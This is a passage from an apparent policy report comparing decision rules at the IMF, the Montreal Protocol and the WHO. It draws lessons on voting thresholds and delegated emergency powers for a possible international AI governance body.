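The pandemic also led to calls for a new allocation of SDRs, which members can exchange for hard currency without taking a loan. An allocation needs 85 percent of the voting power. On 16 April 2020 the US Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, rejected the idea, noting that about 70 percent of the SDRs would go to G20 countries, most of which did not need them, and only 3 percent to the poorest countries. The proposal stalled until his successor, Janet Yellen, supported it on 25 February 2021. The Governors approved an allocation worth $650 billion on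 2 August. The vote came 473 days after Mnuchin's refusal, and 315 of those days passed before the United States changed its position.

Mnuchin's figures were broadly right, so there was a reasonable argument for the refusal. But under a simple majority, the other members could have weighed that argument and still gone ahead.

Quota reform was slower still. The G20 agreed in October 2010 to shift quota shares towards emerging economies and double total quotas, and the Governors approved the reform that December. The US Congress did not pass it until December 2015, and it took effect on 26 January 2016. By then 149 members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted the amendment the reform depended on, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*. Without the United States, their share would have been about 77 percent.

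The same thing is happening with the next increase. In December 2023 the Governors approved a 50 percent rise in every member's quota, which takes effect only when members with 85 percent of quotas have consented in writing. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reports that 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had done so by 29 October 2025. The United States had not, and even if all the other remaining members had consented, the total would have been only about 82.6 percent.

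The paper proposed giving members six more months, which requires only a majority of the votes cast. Staff finished it on 31 October and asked the Executive Board to approve it by 7 November without a meeting.

| Decision | Threshold | Period measured | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later deadline for consents, 2025 | Simple majority | Staff paper to planned approval | 7 |
| Loan to South Korea, 1997 | Simple majority | Request to approval | 13 |
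| SDR allocation, 2009 | 85 percent | G20's call to Governors' approval | 127 |
| Loan to Sri Lanka, 2022–23 | Simple majority | Terms agreed with staff to approval | 200 |
| SDR allocation, 2020–21 | 85 percent | American refusal to Governors' approval | 473 |
| Quota reform, 2010–16 | 85 percent, plus national approvals | Governors' approval to entry into force | 1,868 |

### How much of the delay comes from the threshold

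A simple majority does not guarantee speed. Korea's loan took 13 days. Sri Lanka's needed the same majority but took longer, because the IMF wanted assurances before the vote that Sri Lanka's creditors, including China, would reduce its debts. Staff and the government agreed on terms on 1 September 2022, but the Board did not vote until 20 March 2023.

The 85 percent threshold does not always cause long delays. On 2 April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 called for $250 billion in new SDRs, and the Governors approved them on 7 August. Approval still took four months, even though the United States supported the plan from the start and every other large member was in favour.

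Quota increases are the cleanest test of the threshold because the IMF publishes a running count of consents. Under a threshold of 70 percent, the current increase would have had enough consents by October 2025, and the 2010 reform could have taken effect without waiting for Congress. But no member's quota can change without its consent, so the IMF would have gone ahead without the extra American money. If every other member had taken up the current increase, the American share of quotas would have fallen from 17.4 to 12.3 percent, and the United States would have lost its veto. Had it foreseen this, it would never have accepted the lower threshold.

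Delay has also done less harm here than it would in an emergency. While waiting for the new quotas, the IMF has kept most of its borrowing agreements with individual creditors in force. In 2025 it said that it had adequate resources and that its lending capacity had temporarily fallen by about 2 percent because six creditors had not yet ratified their extensions. The long delays affect the Fund's permanent finances and division of power, while the Fund continues to approve crisis loans by simple majority.

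An AI body could copy that division. It could require a high threshold for changes to its powers or voting weights, and a simple majority for measures whose terms members had settled in advance, such as a short testing delay once a model reached an agreed level of danger.

But the IMF's record supports majority voting on emergency help, such as sending engineers and computing power to a country under cyberattack, more strongly than on emergency restrictions. Korea asked for its loan, and the creditors had already paid their quotas or promised to lend, so a member that disliked the loan did not have to do anything more after losing the vote. A government that lost a vote on halting its leading company's model would have to act against its own interests.

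### Influence without a vote

The political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that the United States has considerable influence over IMF loans even though it cannot veto them. In his account, the formal votes give other members more say than their economic strength alone would, which makes them willing to take part. In return, they let the leading state take control informally when its vital interests are at stake. They accept this as long as it is rare, because an IMF without the United States would be worth much less to them.

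Stone's statistical evidence comes mainly from the conditions attached to loans. In programmes from 1992 to 2002, he found that countries important to the United States faced fewer conditions, but mainly when they were in enough trouble to ask Washington for help. His earlier work on Africa and the former communist countries found that well-connected borrowers also got lighter punishment when they broke the terms. These are correlations, and the IMF may have had its own reasons to be lenient with large or strategically placed economies. But those reasons would not easily explain why the advantage appears mostly when a country needs US help.

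In January 1995, after Congress balked at a rescue of Mexico, the Clinton administration asked the IMF to provide a larger share of the money. The Board approved $17.8 billion on 1 February, but several European directors abstained in protest at how little time they had been given. During the Korean talks, David Lipton, a senior US Treasury official, flew to Seoul and pressed for stricter terms.

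American influence can also keep a loan off the agenda. In March 2020 Iran asked for about $5 billion in emergency help with the pandemic. The United States said it opposed the loan, and the request never reached a vote. The Fund said it was still gathering information, so American opposition may not have been the only reason. The decision to wait was up to management and staff, and no voting threshold applies to it.

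When the leading state wants action, informal control can make a body faster, as it did in Mexico's case. It does not help when the danger comes from the leading state's own companies. A body that relied on it for AI emergencies would act quickly against other countries' models but slowly, or not at all, against American ones.

### Who stays, and who complains

In 2007, Blomberg and Broz argued for weighting votes by contribution, using a model of the IMF as insurance that rich countries finance and poor countries use. According to Petróczy's summary of their result, rich countries provide more money when votes follow contributions, because contributing then gives them control over how the IMF spends it. Intelsat, which ran communications satellites, also used weighted votes.

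The IMF only partly ties votes to financial contributions. It supplements quotas with loans from willing members, but these loans bring no extra votes. Japan provides 18 percent of the largest standing credit line but has 6 percent of the votes. China is the second largest lender under the separate bilateral agreements, to which the United States does not contribute. If votes also reflected loans, Japan and China would have a larger share.

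Developing countries have objected for half a century. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, quotes their joint demand of 1976 for "greater representation and weight" in both the IMF and the World Bank. They argue that borrowers live with the conditions attached to loans and should help decide them. The 50 percent quota increase leaves members' shares unchanged because the percentage is the same for everyone. In October 2025 the governor of Ethiopia's central bank welcomed the increase but also called for a "timely and equitable" realignment, according to ENA's *NBE Governor Eyob Calls for Accelerated IMF Quota Reform* (2025).

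These complaints have seldom led a country to leave. Poland, Cuba and Indonesia withdrew during the Cold War, and all but Cuba later returned. A poor country that left would lose access to emergency loans, so its continued membership is weak evidence that it finds the voting fair.

Dissatisfied members have built alternatives instead. After the 1997 crisis, East Asian governments accumulated large reserves and set up a network of mutual credit lines that later became a $240 billion pool. BRICS countries agreed on a $100 billion pool in 2014. Neither pool made a loan in its first decade, and both require a country to have an IMF programme to borrow most of its allowance. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded, has been much more active. It also weights its votes. Major decisions require 75 percent of the vote and China holds about 26 percent, so China can veto them,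 as the United States can at the IMF.

The IMF has made little progress on reform. According to Bretton Woods Project (2023), the United States alone blocked a change in quotas in the review that ended in 2020. The next review produced the equal increase that still lacks American consent. Members have postponed the deadline several times, most recently to 15 November 2026. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Fund had sufficient resources and affirmed American support for a quota-based IMF, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

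The next general review is due by 2028. Nordquist and Christoph warn in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (2024) that members will see its result as illegitimate if shares do not shift, especially towards China and India. They add that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger share. In April 2026, members agreed on the principles that shares should better reflect the world economy but that no single review should change any member's share excessively.

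Reviewing voting weights every five years and changing them in small steps suits economies, because their relative sizes change slowly. If an AI body weighted votes by countries' computing power or the quality of their models, the weights could be out of date within a year. The body would need a formula that updated them automatically, because members who stood to lose votes would otherwise have a strong incentive to delay the changes.

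## Double majority: the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have changed their limits on ozone-destroying chemicals seven times through adjustments, which bind all 198 parties, including any that voted no. None of these changes had to wait for a legislature, unlike the IMF's quota reform, which the US Congress held up for five years.

### From assessment to obligation

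The procedure is in paragraph 9 of *Article 2*, as currently published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Governments decide how to respond, but they must base any adjustment on assessments that expert panels make at least every four years. Separate panels cover atmospheric science, the effects on health and the environment, and technology and costs. The technology panel alone draws on more than 150 volunteers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

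The Secretariat must send any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. They may vote only if they have exhausted those efforts. To pass, a proposal then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting.

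After adoption, the United Nations formally notifies every party. The adjustment takes effect without ratification six months after this notification, unless the decision sets another date. A government that cannot accept it can leave the treaty on one year's notice. Adjustments have usually taken effect about eight months after adoption, so a government that gave notice the day after losing a vote would still be bound by the adjustment for about four months.

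### From shares of consumption to two groups

The 1987 text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* set a different second test, which required the two thirds of parties in favour to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The United States, Western Europe and Japan used most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, so together they could block any proposal. Developing countries used far too little to block anything under this test. The test also had a perverse effect, because a country that cut its consumption quickly would lose influence to those that did not.

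At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties replaced this test with a requirement for majorities of both groups, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), the text of the London Amendment. Developing countries also gained a Multilateral Fund, to which developed countries contribute and which covers the agreed extra costs of complying. The parties take decisions on the Fund by the same double majority, and both groups have balanced representation on its executive committee. Developed countries promised to transfer substitute technologies on "fair and most favourable conditions". If a developing country reports that it cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived, the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter.

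China stayed out of the treaty until 1991 and India until 1992. Both had demanded financial help, so the Fund probably mattered more to them than the voting rule did. The two are hard to separate, though, because control over the Fund depends on the voting rule.

### Two thirds in favour, and still no adjustment

Suppose 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries and 40 developed, which is close to the real proportion. To pass, an adjustment needs 100 votes, or two thirds of the total. These must include at least 56 developing countries and 21 developed ones, a majority of each group.

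| Developing countries in favour | Developed countries in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | 105 (70%) | Fails: no majority of developed countries |
| 79 | 21 | 100 (67%) | Passes |
| 60 | 40 | 100 (67%) | Passes |
| 55 | 40 | 95 (63%) | Fails: short of two thirds, and no majority of developed countries' counterparts |

In the last row the developing countries split 55 to 55, but the proposal would have failed the overall two-thirds requirement anyway. If $A$ developing and $N$ developed countries vote, a proposal backed by every developed country and half of the developing ones gets $N + A/2$ votes, which is less than two thirds of the total whenever $N < A/2$. The requirement for a separate majority of developing countries therefore matters only when developed countries cast at least a third of the votes.

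Developed countries made up a much larger share of the parties in 1990. In a meeting of 30 developed and 30 developing countries, a proposal with 30 votes from the first group and 12 from the second would fail despite having 70 percent of the total. As more developing countries joined, the two-thirds threshold became enough to protect them. The double majority now mainly protects developed countries, 20 of which could block a proposal in the 150-party example.

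The double majority protects donors by preventing developing countries from voting themselves money. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the Fund's next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier budgets. The technology panel had first estimated that the Fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. Donors had argued that this estimate was inflated and that the Fund had not spent its last budget.

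### Seven rounds of adjustments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the last of them in 2018.

| Adopted | In force | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | Replaced a 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000; did the same for most uses of halons, which put out fires |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | Moved the end of CFCs up to 1996 and of halons to 1994; also moved up the dates for carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform |
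| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 | Lowered developed countries' cap on HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs; set a 2010 end date for the pesticide methyl bromide; gave developing countries their first limits on both |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | Moved the end of methyl bromide up to 2005 in developed countries and set 2015 for developing ones |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 | Reduced the extra production that developed countries could make for developing ones |
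| Montreal, September 2007 | May 2008 | Moved the end of most HCFC use in developing countries from 2040 to 2030, and tightened the steps for developed ones |
| Quito, November 2018 | June 2019 | Allowed small amounts of HCFCs for a few more uses, such as older fire-protection equipment |

The end dates in the first two rows are for developed countries, while developing countries had longer. Some changes were small. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from Vienna, changes the HCFC cap only by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight". The first two rounds made much larger changes. In 1987 the parties had planned only to halve CFCs by the end of the 1990s, but five years later developed countries had agreed to end them by 1996. The procedure can also relax limits, as the Quito adjustment did.

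### Eight months against two years

An amendment adds new chemicals or new kinds of obligation. It binds only the parties that ratify it, and it enters into force after a set number, usually 20, have done so. At four meetings, the parties adopted both an amendment and an adjustment, which allows a fairly clean comparison because the same governments made both decisions at the same time.

| Meeting | Months until the adjustment took effect | Months until the amendment took effect |
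|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 8 | 25 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 10 | 19 |
| Montreal, 1997 | 9 | 26 |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8 | 27 |
| Kigali, 2016 | No adjustment | 27 |

The London adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the US Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and it bound every party. The amendment from the same meeting took effect in August 1992 for its first 20 or so parties, and the rest joined one at a time.

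The Kigali Amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the older coolants. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate strongly. Several governments first proposed controls in 2009, and the parties agreed on them only in October 2016. The fluorocarbon industry's *Kigali Amendment* records that twenty parties had ratified by 17 November 2017. The text ruled out a start before 2019, so ratification explains only about half of the 27 months between agreement and entry into force.

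The longer delay came in ratification. China and India ratified in 2021 and the United States in 2022. In August 2026 Madagascar became the 174th party to ratify, and the amendment took effect there on 8 November, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). By mid-November 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 therefore still had no obligations on HFCs ten years after the agreement.

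If Kigali had been an adjustment, it could have bound every party by mid-2017. But governments might not have agreed to that, because an amendment is easier to accept when they can delay or refuse ratification. Slow ratification has also done less damage than one might expect. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

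### A vote that nobody has used

The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. In July 2026 they came close to their first vote of any kind, over a seat on the committee that reviews compliance. The Ozone Secretariat's *OEWG48* (2026) described voting as "unprecedented in the 40 year history" of the treaty.

The dispute had begun the previous November, when the Eastern European group could not agree on a candidate. Czechia nominated itself and Russia objected. Instead of voting, the parties postponed the election for eight months and left the seat empty. On 14 July the group agreed on Azerbaijan, and the meeting elected it by acclamation and closed after 50 minutes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026). The approaching vote may have pushed the group to compromise.

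The option to vote can affect bargaining over an adjustment even if it is never used. A reluctant country cannot block an adjustment alone. It needs enough allies to make up more than a third of all the votes or half of one group. A country without that many allies has good reason to settle for a modest concession. In the earlier example of a holdout, a fallback worth 70 percent of the gain limited the holdout to 30 percent, assuming the others were willing to vote. If breaking the custom of not voting, which has lasted almost 40 years, would take away another 20 percent of the gain, the fallback is worth only 50 percent and the holdout can demand half.

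The parties' reluctance to vote may have helped the United States win an exemption for methyl bromide. Developed countries were due to stop using the chemical in 2005, except for critical uses that the parties approved. The United States asked to keep using about 10,000 tonnes. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, called an extra meeting, and agreed the following March on 8,942 tonnes, about 90 percent of the request. This evidence is only suggestive, because the parties may have found most of the request justified, and exemptions do not go through the adjustment procedure.

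Consensus also leaves a large gap in the evidence, because no party has ever lost a vote on an adjustment. Governments have accepted binding limits without ratification when they agreed to them during negotiations, but nobody knows whether 20 or 30 outvoted governments would carry out a phase-out they had opposed.

### What binds in American law

A lawsuit over the methyl bromide exemption showed how much depends on the form of a decision. When the parties approved the 8,942 tonnes, they said that 1,283 should come from existing stocks and that governments should take available stocks into account before allowing new production. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the maximum new production of 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks seemed to be at least as large as the entire exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that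 the EPA had violated the parties' decisions.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled against the Council. Judge Randolph wrote for the court that decisions by the Protocol's parties are political commitments, which other governments can enforce through negotiation but American courts cannot enforce. He added that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about whether Congress could give lawmaking power to an international body.

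Congress gave adjustments a different status in advance by defining the Montreal Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", along with amendments that have entered into force. Both sides in the case agreed that the exemption was not an adjustment, so the court did not have to decide whether that definition raises the same constitutional problem.

Congress can also withdraw this status. In 1998 it told the EPA to follow the methyl bromide schedule as it stood on 21 October of that year and to be no stricter. A later adjustment that tightened the schedule would still have bound the United States internationally, but the EPA would have needed a new law to apply it. An international body whose rules are supposed to take effect quickly therefore needs its members to write the treaty's clause for this into their own laws and keep it there.

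### Where the procedure stops

Adjustments cover only chemicals that the treaty already lists, and nitrous oxide, which also damages the ozone layer, is not listed. In July 2026 Lesotho asked for a scientific and technical assessment of the gas, but withdrew the request after saying that African countries needed to discuss it further. Several Gulf states opposed taking the subject up, saying that farmers depend on the gas's main sources, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Controlling nitrous oxide would require an amendment, which any government could decline to ratify.

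The procedure is also slow for an emergency. An adjustment requires six months' notice before the meeting and usually takes effect eight months after adoption, so the process normally takes at least 14 months. The parties can set an earlier effective date, but the treaty has no exception to the notice period. That pace suits chemicals that stay in the atmosphere for decades, and it might suit periodic changes to the amount of computing power above which an AI model needs testing.

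It is also hard to know how much of the treaty's success to credit to the voting rule. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. The Fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Parties may not trade controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, which makes staying out expensive. Scientists can detect cheating by measuring the air, as they did when emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2013. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, the treaty's first such penalty, because it had repeatedly exceeded its limits. With these reasons to cooperate, governments might have accepted several other voting rules.

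### Who belongs to which group

Other bodies also require two or more majorities, but they divide their members differently, which changes who can block a decision.

| Body | What a proposal needs if consensus fails | Who can block it through the extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Two thirds of votes, with majorities of developing and developed countries | Half of the developed countries voting |
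| Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries | 60 percent of participating countries and 60 percent of contributions | Donors of more than 40 percent of the money |
| Council of the European Union | 55 percent of states and 65 percent of population | Four or more states with over 35 percent of the population |
| Council of the International Seabed Authority | Two thirds of votes, with no chamber's majority opposed | Three states in a chamber of four |

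The Global Environment Facility's second test gives donors blocking power in proportion to their contributions, much as the IMF's voting weights do. The EU counts the same governments twice, first by number and then by population. Germany, France and Italy have almost half of the EU's population but cannot block a proposal without a fourth state. The 13 smallest members can block one under the first count, although they have only about a tenth of the population.

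The Seabed Authority's 36-member Council gives particular interests the most protection. It has four-state chambers for the largest consumers of the metals found on the seabed, the largest investors in seabed mining and the largest exporters of those metals from mines on land, and another chamber for developing countries. Forethought describes the rule as requiring a majority in every chamber, but the 1994 agreement requires only that no chamber's majority oppose the decision, so abstaining does not block it. Even so, three members of a four-state chamber can block a measure that the other 33 Council members support. The United States has never taken up the seat that the agreement reserved for it in the consumers' chamber.

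The Montreal Protocol's groups give a single indispensable country much less protection. China has one vote among more than 140 in the developing group, yet it accounted for 79 percent of the reported generation of HFC-23 in 2023. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas formed as a by-product of making a coolant. The 1987 test would have given heavy users extra weight, but the present test does not. Countries may also dispute group membership, since it affects who pays into the Fund and who receives money from it. The parties have repeatedly postponed deciding whether the State of Palestine counts as a developing country under the treaty.

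An AI body that required a separate majority among the countries with leading laboratories would have to decide how many countries to include in that group. If only the United States and China qualified, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. In a group of five, any three could outvote the other two, which might include the country with the most advanced models.

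## Delegated emergency powers: the WHO Director-General

The WHO's member states have delegated the decision to declare an international emergency to the Director-General, so they don't have to vote on it. In May 2026, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an Ebola epidemic an international emergency two days after a laboratory had identified the virus. By comparison, an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol takes at least 14 months. The Director-General has few other delegated powers beyond giving advice, and governments are free to ignore both the declaration and the advice.

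### From notification to declaration

The Director-General's emergency powers come from the International Health Regulations (IHR), a binding agreement that the WHO's members rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. A state that finds an unusual outbreak must assess whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, but it must first ask the state to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to reply.

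The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the current rules. It defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the WHO's formal alarm, as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. Under Article 12, a Director-General who believes such an event is under way must consult the affected state. If the two agree that it is, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC.

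The final decision belongs to the Director-General in both cases. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, stresses that consultation comes before a declaration, so the declaration is not a unilateral act. The affected state can present its case to the committee and nominate an expert to serve on it, but it cannot veto the decision or have the meeting postponed. An AI body could use the same rules to give the government of a developer's home country a fair hearing without letting it delay the decision.

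After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or isolating patients. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice". The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they cannot continue past the second annual Health Assembly after the declaration. The second limit has proved weak. On a plain reading, the polio recommendations of May 2014 should have ended in May 2015, but the WHO has kept renewing them, and the polio emergency is now in its thirteenth year.

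### A higher alarm

The Assembly amended the Regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024. *Ebola preparedness in Sierra Leone during the 2026 Bundibugyo virus emergency* dates the amendments' entry into force to September 2025. They create a second category, the pandemic emergency, which PAHO (2024) describes as a higher level of alarm. To qualify, a communicable disease must first be a PHEIC and then meet four further conditions:

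- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The Director-General can therefore declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full. But the new category brings almost no new powers, because the WHO must help countries obtain vaccines and medicines in every PHEIC, and its recommendations are not binding in either a PHEIC or a pandemic emergency. The category would matter more if member states finished the pathogen-sharing annex, under which manufacturers would set aside part of their production in a pandemic emergency.

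Think Global Health reports that the amendments also set up national authorities and a committee of all parties to support implementation. The text describes the committee as "facilitative and consultative in nature only", so it cannot penalize a state that ignores the rules. Negotiators considered but dropped an intermediate alert below a PHEIC, which would have let the Director-General warn governments earlier and with less disruption.

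### Nine declarations

| Emergency | First alert to the WHO | First committee meeting | Declaration | Days from alert to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 |
| Polio | Long-standing disease | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | – |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Zika and birth defects | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | 94 |
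| Ebola, Kivu (DRC) | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Mpox, a deadlier strain | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 265 |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

The alert dates involve some judgement. For Zika the table uses Brazil's report of birth defects, and for the second mpox emergency it uses the WHO's first bulletin on how the strain was spreading. Some of the delay was reasonable, since few outbreaks warrant a global alarm on the day they are reported.

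Excluding polio and the 2026 epidemic, the seven declarations took 967 days in total, and 654 of those days passed before a committee had met. Only the Director-General can convene a committee, so most of the delay came at a stage when one official could have acted without a vote. Delegation removes the time that members spend bargaining, but the official may still hesitate.

### Ebola in 2014

Guinea reported Ebola to the WHO in March 2014, and Liberia confirmed its first cases within about a week. According to *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, the outbreak met the legal criteria for an emergency in March. Médecins Sans Frontières, which was treating many of the patients, called the epidemic unprecedented on 31 March and out of control in June. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not convene a committee until August, after an infected traveller had flown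 to Lagos. By then the WHO had counted 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The committee agreed unanimously that the outbreak was an emergency, and Chan declared one on 8 August.

Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 show that senior staff had discussed a declaration in early June. One memo warned that the affected countries might see it as a hostile act and cooperate less. Staff also worried about the effect on the countries' economies. Members had delegated the decision to the Director-General so that they would not have to bargain over it, but the Director-General anticipated their objections and waited.

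Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, offers another explanation, based on internal documents and interviews. By 2014 the WHO's staff had come to regard Ebola as a neglected tropical disease rather than a potential global threat, so their system for ranking dangers placed it low. The two accounts are compatible, because staff who thought that Ebola always died out in remote villages had less reason to risk a quarrel with three governments.

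*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* proposes making a country's need for outside help a main condition for a declaration. This would have led to a much earlier declaration in West Africa, because clinics there were overwhelmed long before case numbers looked large to officials in Geneva. It would also lead to more declarations, since many poor countries need help with ordinary outbreaks.

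### COVID-19 and the week in January

The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its Emergency Committee met on 22 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Tedros asked the members to meet again the next day, by which time China had reported 557 confirmed cases, but they were still divided. Several thought it was too early for an emergency declaration, given its "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

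Tedros could have declared an emergency anyway. Instead he flew to Beijing for talks and reconvened the committee on 30 January. Almost all its members now favoured a declaration, and he made one that evening. China's count had reached 7,711, nearly 14 times the earlier figure, and 18 other countries had reported cases. Laboratories were also testing many more people, so infections had grown less than the case count in that week.

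The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO's members had requested, concluded in 2021 that Tedros could have declared the emergency at the first meeting, a week earlier than he did. The panel was harsher on governments, most of which took few serious measures until March, and it called February 2020 a lost month. An earlier declaration would have helped only where governments were going to act on it.

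### Mpox and the split committee

Britain reported a case of mpox to the WHO on 7 May 2022. On 23 June, with about 3,000 cases in 47 countries, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. When it met again on 21 July, there were over 14,000 cases, and members opposed a declaration by nine to six. Two days later Tedros declared an emergency, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's majority support.

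Members who opposed the declaration argued that very few patients had died, that nearly all the cases were among men who have sex with men, and that an alarm might stigmatise them. Those in favour pointed to rapid spread in countries that had never had sustained transmission. Under the panel formula given earlier, with the same assumptions, six votes out of 15 justify action if a missed danger is more than about 114 times as bad as a false alarm. The declaration bound nobody, so a false alarm would have done fairly little harm, and the decision was at least defensible.

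Reported cases peaked in August, and Tedros ended the emergency the following May. Vaccination and changes in behaviour reduced cases, but nobody has shown how much the declaration contributed to either. Member states did not punish Tedros for overriding the majority, although such an override would probably cause more trouble if it imposed obligations.

### Bundibugyo in 2026

In April 2026 four health workers died within four days in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (Mukesh Kapila, 2026) calls such a cluster the classic warning of a viral haemorrhagic fever. The WHO received an alert about an unknown deadly illness on 5 May. On 15 May the national laboratory found Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus, in 8 of 13 samples, according to *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*. Uganda confirmed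 an imported case that day and another the next day.

Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, according to the WHO's own statement, though PAHO's *Public Health Emergency of International Concern related to Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026) gives the date as 16 May. The two countries had ten confirmed cases, and the DRC had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), Tedros justified acting on such limited data by citing the high share of positive samples, which suggested a much larger outbreak, and the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment.

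The Director-General told reporters on 20 May that no Director-General had ever declared an emergency before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the epidemic was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. He issued the temporary recommendations on 22 May (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) already allowed the Director-General to declare an emergency before consulting the committee if the affected state agreed, so the change in order did not depend on the 2024 amendments. Earlier Directors-General had chosen to ask the committee first. The one legal objection is that Article 12 also lists the committee's advice among the things that the Director-General "shall consider" in deciding whether there is an emergency, and on 17 May there was no advice to consider.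 The committee agreed with the decision two days later, so the objection had no practical effect.

The Director-General can use this shortcut only if the affected states agree that there is an emergency. The DRC and Uganda both cooperated, and Tedros thanked them for their frankness. If either had disputed the emergency, he would have had to consult the committee first. An AI body with the same rule could act within hours when a government asked for help with a dangerous model, but it would be slower when the government wanted to protect the model's developer.

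The declaration itself took only two days. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that genetic sequencing suggests the outbreak began in February, so even an immediate declaration on 5 May would have come about three months late. Doctors had mistaken early cases for malaria and typhoid, and laboratories had first tested for the more common Ebola virus.

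### What a declaration changes

Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the responses to H1N1, Ebola and Zika in a 2018 article. They found that slow mobilisation after detection caused more delay than poor surveillance did. The responses were faster when the disease was new and when Americans had caught it, but not when the outbreak was more severe or threatened more people. Three cases can only suggest such patterns, and Hoffman and Silverberg presented them as hypotheses. The 2026 epidemic doesn't fit the main finding, because most of the delay came before detection.

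In 2020, Lucia Mullen and colleagues reviewed the committees' public statements and found that they had applied the legal criteria inconsistently. In the clearest example, from April 2019, the committee for the Kivu epidemic saw "no added benefit" in declaring an emergency, although benefit is not one of the criteria in the Regulations. Committees were apparently weighing the consequences of a declaration along with the facts. That is sensible in itself, but it makes their advice harder to predict or check.

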